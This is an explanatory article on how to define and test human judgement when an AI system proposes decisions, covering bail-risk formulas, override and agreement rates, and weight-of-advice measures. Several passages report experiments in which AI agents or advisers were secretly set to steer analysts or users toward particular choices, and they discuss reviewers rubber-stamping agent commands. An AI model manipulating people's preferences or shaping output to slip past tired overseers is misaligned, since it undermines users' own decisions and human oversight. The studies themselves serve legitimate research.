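# How to observe and test human judgement when an AI system proposes the decision

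## What judgement means and what changes when an AI proposes the answer

In AI-advised decision-making, a computer system proposes an outcome, a score, a ranking or an option, and a person makes the final decision. Some courts use it to decide bail, some hospitals to read scans, and some research teams to choose how to analyse their data. The person can accept, change or reject the proposal. Institutions usually keep a person in this role because they want human judgement, and some laws require it. Anyone who wants to test whether the person exercised judgement must first define the word, because people who study decisions use it to mean several different things.

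### A bail hearing and its parts

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first court appearance decides whether an arrested person leaves on a signature bond, which needs no deposit, or must post cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial there in which the judge saw the results of a risk formula in only some hearings, chosen at random. The formula, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses nine factors covering criminal history and age. It gives the arrestee one score on a six-step scale for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A second formula combines these scores with other information, such as the county's resources and how much misbehaviour it will tolerate, and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond. This is very simple AI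 by the standards of 2026, which makes it a good place to start because the parts of the decision are easy to tell apart.

The facts are everything the judge can learn about the arrestee and the charge, including much that the formula doesn't use. The recommendation is the proposal. The judge's choice of bond or bail is the final decision, and the outcome is whether the arrestee appears in court and whether they commit another crime. A final decision that differs from the proposal is an override. In 948 hearings where the judge had the recommendation, the judge overrode it 232 times, and in 162 of those chose a signature bond when the formula recommended cash bail.

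The file does not record other parts of the decision. It omits any view the judge had already reached before looking at the recommendation (the first answer), and what the same judge would have decided in the same case with no recommendation or with the opposite one (the counterfactual decision). When the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns how the arrestee would have behaved on a signature bond. The decision also doesn't always determine whether the arrestee stays in jail. Some arrestees pay the bail and go home, while some with signature bonds stay in jail because immigration or other authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

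### The act, the result and the capacity

"Judgement" can mean an act, its result, or a person's capacity. A judge weighs a case for ten minutes (the act), announces cash bail (the result), and is known among colleagues for good judgement (the capacity). The claim that the judge "exercised judgement" is about the act, and the claim that an AI tool "erodes judgement" is usually about the capacity. Both need evidence beyond the court file, which records results.

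The difference matters in practice because a person can have the capacity and not use it. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes five experiments, with 3,132 participants, in which Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked people questions and let them answer "I don't know". In one experiment, 35 per cent of responses were "I don't know" when there was no AI, compared with 1 per cent when AI advice appeared automatically. Rewarding accuracy made people more accurate and more willing to withhold an answer, with or without the AI. The experimenters concluded that "what AI changes is willingness, not capacity". Even with the reward, though, people answered "I don't know" far less often with the AI than without it, so the experiment shows that they could recover some of the habit, but not whether they could recover all of it. The questions were also designed so that the advice was almost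 always wrong, and nobody yet knows whether the same drop occurs when advice is usually right.

There are at least three serious accounts of what a person does when judging, and a tester in the bail court would look for quite different things depending on which one they accepted.

### Estimating something uncertain

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, treat judgement as measurement, with a human mind for the instrument. An interview with Kahneman by the bank UBS spells this out: to judge is to place an object on a scale, be it a probability, a size or a decision, and what separates judging from other measuring is the uncertainty. Like any instrument, a mind can err in two ways. Bias is the average error. Noise is the scatter, and LSE (2022), in a review of the book, splits it into the scatter between people who look at the same case and the scatter within one person who looks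 at it twice. If noise is the standard deviation of the errors, the two add up neatly:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

So reducing squared noise improves accuracy exactly as much as reducing squared bias by the same amount. Noise can be large. The book cites a study in which 208 criminal judges recommended sentences for the same 16 invented cases. In one case, the average sentence was 1.1 years in prison, but one judge recommended 15 years.

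On this account, a judge at a bail hearing has to estimate the chance that the arrestee will miss court or commit a crime. A tester would compare the judge's decisions with what the arrestees went on to do. The tester would also give the same file to several judges, or to one judge twice some months apart, and see how much their decisions vary.

A tester can measure noise without knowing the right answer, but noise becomes hard to interpret once an AI proposes answers. Ten judges who all copy the recommendation show no noise. Their consistency would look like better judgement, even though they might have stopped judging the cases themselves.

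### Seeing how a rule bears on a case

In an older tradition, estimating is only part of judgement. Aristotle used the word *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom, for the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to act on it. *Seven Elements of Phronesis* (Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues, 2023) breaks a modern version of the idea into not-knowing, emotion, sensory perception, experience, intuition, theoretical knowledge and craft skill. The paper's example of not-knowing, the least familiar of these, is an emergency room nurse who has asked all the standard questions and got routine answers, but stays alert to the possibility that the case is not routine.

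In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant gave the classic explanation of why better rules cannot replace judgement. A rule does not settle by itself whether a given case falls under it. A second rule for applying the first would raise the same problem, and so on without end. At some point a person must simply recognise that the case falls under the rule, and Kant called the power to do so judgement. He thought practice could sharpen this power but instruction could not supply it, which is why a doctor or a judge may know all the rules and still apply them badly.

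Suppose a rule requires cash bail from people who have skipped court before, and an arrestee once missed a hearing because she was in hospital. Someone has to decide whether that counts as skipping court. The county could add an exception for medical emergencies, but someone would then have to decide whether it covers a man who missed his hearing because his child was in hospital. In 1921 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo imagined an ideal code "at once so flexible and so minute" that it would hold the fitting rule for every conceivable situation, though he doubted that anyone could ever write it. Lucy (2023), in *Algorithms and adjudication*, quotes the passage while defending the need for human judges in hard cases on appeal. If Kant is right, even a complete code would need a reader who could tell which situation had come up.

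A tester who holds this view would care less about the judge's hit rate over several hundred hearings than about whether the hospital stay affected the decision. To find out, the tester would change only that fact, then check whether the decision changes and whether the judge can give a fitting reason for it.

Koutsikouri and colleagues go further and argue that automated systems cannot take over most of their seven elements, because such systems need known data and goals fixed in advance. Their paper is conceptual and does not test this claim by experiment. The claim fits the PSA well, but it fits a current language model much less well, since a language model can ask why the hearing was missed. Their account of what the person has to do holds whether or not they are right about automated systems.

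### Settling what matters and how much

Economists have a narrower use for the word. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, start from the textbook model of choice under uncertainty. A decision-maker picks an action *x*, the world turns out to be in some state *θ*, and the payoff is *u*(*x*, *θ*). A prediction *s* sharpens the probabilities of the states, and the decision-maker then picks the action with the highest expected payoff:

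$$\max_{x \in X} \int u(x,\theta)\, dF(\theta \mid s)$$

In the textbook account, the payoff function *u* is already known. Agrawal and colleagues use "judgement" to mean the effortful process of working it out. A machine may predict that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign, a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 per cent chance of not being there at all. Working out how bad it would be to operate on a benign mass, or to leave a malignant one alone, still requires judgement, however accurate those percentages are.

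In the bail case, two judges can agree on every fact and probability and still decide differently because they weigh the harms differently. Suppose, for simplicity, that cash bail always prevents a new crime and harms only people who would not have committed one. Let *p* be the probability of a new crime, *a* the harm the crime would do, and *b* the harm of needless bail. Cash bail then has the lower expected harm when *pa* is greater than (1 − *p*)*b*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). A judge who thinks needless bail is half as bad as the crime will require cash bail when the risk is above one third, while a judge who thinks it is twice as bad will require it only above two thirds. If an arrestee's risk is 50 per cent, the first judge will require cash bail and the second will not.

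Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would probably count that disagreement as noise, since the outcome for the arrestee depends on which judge is sitting. For Agrawal and colleagues, the disagreement is where the judges exercised judgement. A tester who sides with Agrawal and colleagues would try to recover the threshold each judge applies, check whether it holds steady from case to case, and ask whose threshold it is. The last question matters in Dane County because the second formula already includes the county's tolerance for misbehaviour, so a judge who follows the recommendation accepts that tolerance along with the forecast.

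### From a quality to a measure

A tester can't observe judgement directly, in any of these senses. Psychologists call such a quality a construct, and the rule that turns it into something observable an operationalisation. In Ben-Michael and colleagues' study, the construct is the judge's decision-making ability, and the operationalisation is how well the judge sorts arrestees by what they would do if released on a signature bond. Cash bail counts as correct for someone who would go on to offend, and as an error for someone who would not. This measure belongs to the estimation account and is a reasonable choice for a court that wants to know whether the PSA helps, but it can't show whether the judge noticed the hospital stay.

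Counting overrides is another way to operationalise judgement, and an easy one. If the construct is careful thought, the count is a poor measure of it, because a judge who overrode recommendations by tossing a coin would score well. Some researchers try to build the measure from experts' own standards. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) aims to translate the criteria that experts use when they evaluate AI systems into formal procedures that stay faithful to the experts' underlying judgement. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures its construct, and some critics hold that no measure of judgement will ever capture it well enough.

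Many measures also need ground truth, a correct answer known independently of both the person and the AI. A bank that approves a card payment will often find out later whether it was fraudulent. A bail court has ground truth for only some arrestees. Some decisions, known as judgement calls, have no ground truth because the evidence leaves more than one defensible answer. They make up a growing part of what professionals do with AI.

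### From a score to an agent that argues

The PSA gives the judge a few numbers and a recommendation. The judge still has the file and the people in the courtroom, and chooses between two options that existed before the formula. A modern AI agent can do much more of the work. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to decide whether an invented farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory service for its members. According to *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the board's test was a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent, but the board never said how to measure productivity. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the choices this left open. The analysts could use yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost. They could compare changes over time or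 adjust for differences in level, cover all member farms or only the enrolled ones, and weight farms equally or by production. Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to change whether the service met the board's test.

According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip secretly set which side the agent would favour for each choice. The agent also had instructions to stay honest, falsify nothing and change its mind if the data clearly went the other way. The analysts usually ended up on the agent's side.

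An agent like this affects parts of the decision that a score doesn't, including which facts the person sees. When an AI summarises the evidence, the person judges the summary and may never learn what it left out. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which draws on interviews with 17 scientists, gives the example of a literature review. Unlike the judge in Dane County, the researcher has to check whether the system overlooked conflicting evidence or made claims that the cited papers don't support.

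Another is the set of options. An agent that runs an analysis makes dozens of small choices, and the person sees only the path it took. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had AI agents analyse an immigration dataset that 42 human research teams had already worked on. The agents reproduced 72 per cent of the gap between the estimates of ideologically opposed teams. Yet 78 per cent of the agents' reports satisfied a majority of the human experts who reviewed them, so a careful reader would usually not have objected to the final report. In the experiments in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents with room for discretion framed results in line with their prior beliefs. A user may be able to reduce this effect by specifying the right analysis in advance, but that suits people who already know which analysis they want and so need the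 least help.

An AI agent can also take part in determining the payoffs, which Agrawal and colleagues assumed in 2019 only humans could do. It does so when it argues for yield per hectare over yield per unit of cost. Advice can change what people prefer, too. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues in which 233 people rated their options in financial or emotional decisions before and after talking to an AI adviser. Advisers secretly instructed to promote a worse option raised the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight times, and most participants still called them helpful. Because those advisers were built to mislead, the results are weak evidence of how far an ordinary assistant moves people. They do show that a conversation can change how much weight a person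 gives to different considerations without the person seeing it as pressure.

The timing of the advice also changes. The PSA recommendation arrives once, on paper, so a tester could ask the judge for a first answer just beforehand. The analysts worked with their agent for about an hour, and its suggestions came mixed in with code, tables and casual discussion of the data. By the time an analyst had a view on how to measure productivity, the agent had often helped form it.

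## Why decision records cannot show whether judgement was exercised

An institution that uses AI advice can log what the system proposed and what the person decided, then calculate the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the proposal. Very different ways of deciding can leave the same record, so it is not safe to infer from a high agreement rate that people are rubber-stamping, or from frequent overrides that they are thinking.

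### Four ways to accept a proposal

Suppose an AI system recommends that a bank refuse a loan, and the loan officer refuses it. This could have happened in at least four ways. The officer may have read the application and reached the same view independently. She may have leaned towards approval, then changed her mind because the system's report listed a debt she had missed. She may have still doubted the recommendation but deferred to it because the system is usually right. Or she may have clicked "confirm" without looking.

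These histories differ in what the officer would have done if the system had recommended approval. If she had reached her own view, she would probably still have refused. If the debt she had missed persuaded her, she might have approved the loan, since nothing would have drawn her attention to the debt, but she would have resisted a bad argument. If she deferred or did not look, she would have approved it. An absurd proposal, such as a loan to a dead applicant, might distinguish deference from not looking, because an officer who defers has read the proposal. The log contains only the proposal the system made, so it cannot show how she would have responded to these others.

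Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through by reflex, but careful users would produce the same rate if 97 per cent of the commands were harmless. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposes. To get information about attention that the approval rate could not provide, Anthropic planted one clearly dangerous command for each of 1,053 paid testers, and only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check.

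Written comments provide a little evidence of whether reviewers exercised judgement. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracks code review at one company, where the share of changes with a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent while approvals without comment stayed at about half. A silent approval may still mean that the reviewer read the code and found nothing wrong. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that reviewers with more work than they can handle keep approving and reporting as before, sometimes in batches or based on an applicant's reputation, so the institution still appears to work from outside.

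### Overrides are no clearer

An override shows that the person departed from the machine's suggestion, but not whether they exercised judgement. It could have come from insight, habit, dislike of machines or chance.

Child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether a call needs investigation. They also have the call itself and the county's files. A software fault gave the scoring tool wrong inputs, which made some of the scores wrong, though often only mildly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a wrong score than a right one, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The researchers could detect this difference only because they could recalculate the scores that the tool should have shown.

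Habit is easier to suspect than to prove. At a hospital in Singapore, an alert asked doctors to reconsider whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, report that doctors dismissed 91.2 per cent of 66,049 alerts, and that they dismissed 72.5 per cent of all the alerts in under three seconds. The researchers gave each doctor a habit strength *H*, which they updated after every alert:

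$$H_{t+1} = H_t + \alpha\,(a_t - H_t)$$

Here *a* is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and *α* sets how fast the habit forms. Doctors with a higher *H* were more likely to dismiss the next alert. But the alert came back whenever a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone acted on it, so a doctor who decided on Monday that the catheter should stay could dismiss the alert in one second on Tuesday for a good reason. The formula would count that as habit. Interviews support the habit explanation for at least some alerts. One clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that "you just click through them automatically".

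People also judge advice by whether it comes from a machine. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, which found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task does not call for personal treatment. Someone who overrides a proposal in a case that feels personal may therefore be reacting more to the use of AI than to the details of the case.

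Chance can account for many overrides too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75 per cent of the time and participants overrode 30.5 per cent of it. The paper's figures imply that they overrode about 39 per cent of the wrong advice and 28 per cent of the correct advice. They did better than if they had overridden advice at random, but about two thirds of their overrides rejected correct advice.

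In hospitals, the rate at which doctors override alerts is weak evidence of whether the overrides were appropriate. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts. In one of them, doctors overrode 77.4 per cent of drug-allergy alerts and 78.0 per cent of alerts about kidney function. Experts who checked the overrides judged 92 per cent of those for allergies appropriate, but only 12 per cent of those for kidney function. The experts needed patients' charts and published guidelines to make these judgements. Sometimes even a chart is not enough because, as *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* points out, doctors often override an alert because of clinical knowledge that the structured record doesn't contain.

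### Two reviewers with the same agreement rate

In an invented example, an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90 per cent of the time. The correct answer is "yes" in half the cases, and the AI is equally accurate on "yes" and "no" cases. Reviewer A ignores the AI's proposals, works through every case and is right 80 per cent of the time on both "yes" and "no" cases, with errors independent of the AI's. Reviewer B overrides 26 per cent of the proposals at random, without looking at any of the cases.

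A agrees with the AI when both are right or both are wrong, since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

B also agrees with the AI in 74 per cent of cases. But B is right only after accepting a correct proposal or overriding a wrong one:

0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.692

A, who judges every case, is right in 80 per cent of cases, while B, who judges none, is right in 69.2 per cent. Yet without ground truth, nobody could tell their lists of proposals and decisions apart.

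It helps only a little to know how accurate the AI is. Suppose an auditor knows the 90 per cent figure but not which proposals were wrong. Let *x* be the share of all cases in which the reviewer overrides a wrong proposal. The reviewer's accuracy is then

(0.9 − (0.26 − *x*)) + *x* = 0.64 + 2*x*

Since 10 per cent of proposals are wrong, *x* lies between 0 and 0.1, and the reviewer's accuracy could be from 64 to 84 per cent. The auditor could get a single figure by assuming that the reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's. That gives 80 per cent for both reviewers, which is correct for A and wrong for B.

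*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) is more optimistic about records. It argues that if measurement shows that a machine sometimes errs, an operator who never overrides it "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". This test is useful, but it would also flag someone who studies every case and can't spot the errors, and it would miss B altogether. A reviewer who approved everything would be right in 90 per cent of cases. A is right in only 80 per cent, because out of every 100 cases A corrects 8 of the AI's 10 errors but also overturns 18 of its 90 correct answers. An institution might still want A if the AI's errors do much more harm than A's, but it can't learn that from the agreement rate.

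Real records usually include details of the case, and A's overrides might follow a pattern where B's would not. A pattern rules out chance, but it can come from prejudice as easily as from insight. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a sentencing study in which age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice. It also cites a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm. Extra facts, such as whether the defendant was homeless, helped a model predict those judges' decisions but made its predictions worse for the other judges. The researchers could link the pattern to skill only because they had a separate measure of which judges did better.

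### The decision that nobody observed

If the system had proposed the opposite decision in each case, reviewer A would have given the same answers, while reviewer B would also have accepted 74 per cent of the opposite proposals. But each case comes up only once, with one proposal, so the log never shows what a reviewer would have decided given the opposite one.

More records of the same kind do not help. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, distinguishes the statistical problem of having too little data from the identification problem, which would remain even with unlimited data. In his example, someone who knew nothing about optics could watch a person and their reflection move together any number of times without learning whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both. When a reviewer and an AI keep agreeing,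 the reviewer may be following the AI, or both may be responding to the same facts in the file. A million more cases would make the 74 per cent estimate more precise, but the reviewer's accuracy could still be anywhere from 64 to 84 per cent.

Asking people doesn't show whether they exercised judgement either. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of judges who use the Public Safety Assessment, cites earlier experiments in which people underestimated how much algorithmic advice affected them. Interviews can still uncover other things, such as an instruction to defer to the formula, which one judge in the study mentioned.

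*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses two substitutes for the missing decision. One is the person's own first answer. The tester takes the cases where it differs from the AI's answer and counts how often the person switches. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, call this share the reliance level:

$$\gamma = \Pr\left(a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}\right)$$

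Here *a* is the final decision, *y*<sup>AI</sup> is the AI's answer and *y*<sup>H</sup> is the person's own answer. The definition leaves out cases where the two answers match, because the decision is then the same whichever one the person follows. A's reliance level is zero. If B had to write down first answers and kept overriding the AI at random, B's reliance level would be 74 per cent.

The other substitute is a control group that decides without the AI. Suppose 40 per cent of the control group disagree with the AI about a case, but only 10 per cent of those who saw its proposal do. The proposal reduced disagreement by 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, an acceptance rate of 75 per cent. This rate describes the group and can't show which people switched. If some people moved towards the AI's answer and others moved away from it, the two shifts partly cancel out.

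### When there may be no separate view to recover

These methods work best when the person has a view of their own, or would have formed one from the same materials. That is a reasonable assumption for a loan officer with a complete file, but less so when the AI has shaped which facts and options the person considers.

Suppose an analyst first thinks about how to measure farm productivity when an agent suggests yield per hectare. She has no earlier opinion on the question. Without the suggestion, she would have read other things, tried other measures and perhaps come to prefer one of them. Researchers can estimate what such analysts would decide on average without the agent, but those decisions would come from different thinking, not from opinions the analysts already held.

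Decision records also may not show how much choice the person had. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a route planner. It may offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work with the driver on where to go, when to leave and how often to stop. A log entry showing that the driver confirmed the route would be consistent with all three. Even a long exchange of questions and answers is little evidence of choice, because the system may not use the answers.

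Ji (2026) extends this argument in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, using the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, where a person confronts a momentous choice and makes it their own, and drifting, where they slide into a future through inertia or circumstance. On Ji's account, a student who picks the top career on an AI's ranked list may have drifted while appearing to opt, because the ranking had already framed some futures as realistic and left out others. Ji's argument is philosophical, with no experiment, and mainly concerns people's choices about their own lives, but the point about how options are framed applies to professionals as well. If a welfare agency's software turns need into a predicted cost, it has settled part of the question before the caseworker opens the file.

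Teachers, families and institutions also shape what people think of, and a doctor still has her own views after medical school. Ji accepts that outside influence is unavoidable, but argues that AI compresses a slow process of trial, disappointment and revision, so that people quickly reach an answer that feels like their own. It is unclear whether this makes AI's influence different in kind or just faster, but a tester doesn't have to decide. If people choose one option when the AI favours it and another when the AI favours that, the difference measures the AI's influence, whether or not they started with a view free of outside influence.

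The person can also change over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve an agent's work for long stretches grow tired, lose track of what it is doing and get out of practice at the task itself. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which fits the claim about tiredness. The study provides no evidence about lasting loss of skill.

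Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop, which is still a hypothesis. In this loop, tired people approve fluent, confident summaries, developers treat the approvals as evidence of success, and training then favours output that is easy to approve. A rising agreement rate could therefore mean that the agent has improved, that the reviewer has stopped paying attention, or that the output has become easier to skim. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a long plan unfolds. If they are right about skill, even a first answer is an imperfect baseline, because months of working with AI may have changed what the reviewer thinks.

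### Matching the design to the situation

The right design depends on what the tester can observe or control.

| Situation | Design | What it adds to the record |
|---|---|---|
| The person can give a first answer | Record it before showing the proposal, then record the final decision | How often the person switches to the AI's answer when the two differ |
| The tester knows the ground truth | Score every decision, and plant errors if real ones are rare | Whether the person accepts correct proposals more often than wrong ones |
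| The decision hides the outcome | Show the proposal in a random selection of cases, as in the Dane County bail trial | How the proposal changes decisions on average |
| The case has no single right answer | Choose at random which option the AI favours, as in the trial of analysts using a coding agent | How far decisions follow the AI's preference |

Some cases fit more than one row. A hospital can ask a radiologist for an answer before showing the AI's proposal, and later learn from a biopsy whether the patient had cancer. It can then check whether the radiologist switched to the AI's answer when switching would help. But answering first makes people think about the case before they see the proposal, which may change how they use it. To see how people ordinarily use proposals, the tester should randomise the proposals and leave the rest of the routine unchanged.

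## Recording the human's answer before the AI's is shown

To see whether a proposal changed someone's mind, a tester can ask for the person's answer before showing them the proposal. Psychologists did this with human advisors long before AI advisors were common. Their standard procedure, the judge-advisor system, goes back to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). The judge, meaning whoever makes the final decision, gives a first answer, sees the advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first.

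*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used the procedure with AI as the advisor. Participants read a profile of a person, made a prediction with two possible answers and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then read the AI's prediction and explanation and, as an attention check, had to identify the features the AI had highlighted. Finally, they predicted again and rated their confidence again. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a protocol in which accountants record both their first answer and the key evidence for it before they see the AI's output. Recording the evidence helps to distinguish a loan officer who changed her mind because of a debt she had missed from one who changed it for no new reason.

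### How far the answer moves

Suppose a property valuer thinks a flat is worth 100 (in thousands), an AI system proposes 140, and she settles on 120. She has moved half of the way to the proposal. Researchers call this fraction the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{first}}{\text{advice} - \text{first}} = \frac{120-100}{140-100} = 0.5$$

A weight of 0 means that she kept her first answer, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted the AI's. We could not tell how far she moved from her final answer alone because, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out, a person whose final answer is close to the model's may have started close to it or moved a long way towards it.

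In studies of advice the average weight is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, according to Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, so people usually count their own opinion for more than the advisor's. Whether they should depends on who is more accurate. If the valuer's errors and the AI's are independent and neither is biased, the most accurate mixture gives the AI a weight equal to her error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. That is 0.5 if they are equally good, and 0.75 if her error variance is three times the AI's. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) runs the reasoning backwards, from the weight *w* to how precise the person seems to think the AI is relative to herself:

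$$r = \frac{w}{1-w}$$

A weight of 0.25 gives a ratio of one third, as if the valuer thought the AI a third as precise as she is. This interpretation holds only if she weights the two numbers by how much she trusts each. Someone who always splits the difference would get a ratio of 1 without thinking about precision. The tester also needs ground truth to tell whether the valuer was right to move.

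The weight can still be useful without ground truth because it measures influence. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) compares people's rankings before and after they see the AI's answer, in a setting with several defensible answers. It measures the change in rankings separately from people's opinion of the AI and whether they recognised its influence, since a person can move much closer to an adviser's answer without thinking any better of the adviser.

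### Yes-or-no decisions

A loan officer who can only approve or refuse cannot move partway towards the AI's answer. If "approve" counts as 1 and "refuse" as 0, her weight of advice is either 0 or 1 in every case where she and the AI differ at first. The average over those cases is the switch fraction, which is the reliance level defined earlier, calculated from recorded first answers. If she sees 100 applications, disagrees with the AI about 30 and switches in 12 of those, her switch fraction is 40 per cent. Her agreement rate is 82 per cent, provided she never changes an answer that matches the AI's, but the tester learns nothing about the AI's influence from 70 of those 82 agreements because her first answer was already the same.

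With only 30 informative cases, the 95 per cent margin of error around the 40 per cent is about 18 percentage points either way. *Why not both?* (2023) compared four ways of presenting a model's prediction. Depending on the presentation, people switched in 34 to 50 per cent of the cases where they had first disagreed with the model, but there were too few of these cases to tell the four apart statistically. A tester should plan the size of a trial around the expected number of disagreements. This number shrinks as the AI and the staff get better, because two accurate parties seldom differ.

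A switch fraction also misses people who become less confident but keep their answer. Suppose an officer is sure that an application should be refused, reads the AI's case for approval, and then still refuses it but with serious doubts. The officer's weight is zero. The second confidence rating in *More Isn't Always Better* can detect this loss of confidence.

### Where the ratio goes wrong

If the valuer and the AI both say 100, the weight of advice is undefined because its denominator is zero. If their answers are very close, the weight may be absurd. Suppose she first says 100 and the AI says 101. If she ends on 103, perhaps because she remembered the new kitchen, her weight of advice is 3. If she ends on 98, it is −2.

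Researchers usually change weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, which introduces an error. Suppose a valuer ignores the AI, but her estimates vary slightly whenever she repeats them. In two cases she starts at 100, the AI says 110, and she ends on 98 and 102. Her weights are −0.2 and 0.2, which correctly average zero. After the cut-off they become 0 and 0.2, with an average of 0.1, so she seems to have taken some advice. The cut-off also gives someone who deliberately moves away from the AI's answer the same weight of 0 as someone who ignores it.

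Averages can also hide differences in how people respond to advice. If ten valuers each move halfway to the AI's figure, their average weight is 0.5, but it is also 0.5 if five copy the AI and five don't move. In all three sets of studies that Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed, weights clustered at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. In their two-stage model, a person first declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise, and only those who compromise then choose how far to move. For someone worried about deference, the share of outright adoptions is far more informative than the average, although an outright adoption can also come from a good argument. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) similarly separates whether people change their answer from how far they move it. AI advice led more people to change their answers than human advice did in tasks about art,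 cities and census data, but fewer in a task about sarcasm.

The weight also depends on how far the advice is from the first answer. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran six experiments and found that people gave less weight to advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it. With close advice, they were much more likely to leave their estimate unchanged. With distant advice, they moved further in absolute terms but covered a smaller part of the gap. A valuer following this pattern might start at 100 each time, then stay there when the AI suggests 102, move to 120 when it suggests 140, and move to 130 when it suggests 200. Her weights would be 0, 0.5 and 0.3, even though her attitude to the AI is the same throughout.

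If a firm replaces its AI with a more accurate one and the average weight changes, the valuers' trust may not have changed. The new proposals may be closer to their first answers, or further from them. A fair comparison has to match cases on this distance or include it in the analysis. Schultze and colleagues also found that people became more confident after seeing advice close to their own estimate. They had used the advice as confirmation, but the weight does not reflect this use.

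### One model for all the cases

Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, propose to stop dividing case by case. They fit one statistical model to all the final answers together and estimate the weight as part of it. Rebholz (2023), on a poster about the method, gives a version that in slightly simplified notation reads

$$F_{ij} = \omega_{ij} A_{ij} + (1-\omega_{ij})\, I_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad \omega_{ij} = \beta_0 + s_i + t_j$$

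*F* is person *i*'s final answer on task *j*, *A* is the advice, *I* is the first answer, and *ε* is whatever the other terms don't explain. The weight *ω* has a part common to everyone (*β*<sub>0</sub>), a part for the person (*s*) and a part for the task (*t*). The model is called "mixed effects" because it combines common and individual parts. Researchers can add more terms, such as expertise, or whether the advice came from a human or a machine.

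The simplest case, with one weight for everybody, shows why this helps. Least-squares regression then gives an average of the individual ratios in which each ratio counts in proportion to the square of the distance between advice and first answer. Take two of the valuer's cases, the one with a weight of 0.5 at a distance of 40 and the one with a weight of 3 at a distance of 1. Their plain average is 1.75, which is nonsense. The regression gives

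$$\frac{40^2 \times 0.5 + 1^2 \times 3}{40^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.50$$

Cases where the valuer's first answer and the AI's agree exactly add nothing to either sum, so nobody has to delete them or choose a cut-off. But the result now depends mostly on cases where the advice is far from the first answer. People behave differently in those cases, so the model should still include distance. The regression also can't by itself separate valuers who compromise from those who copy the advice or ignore it.

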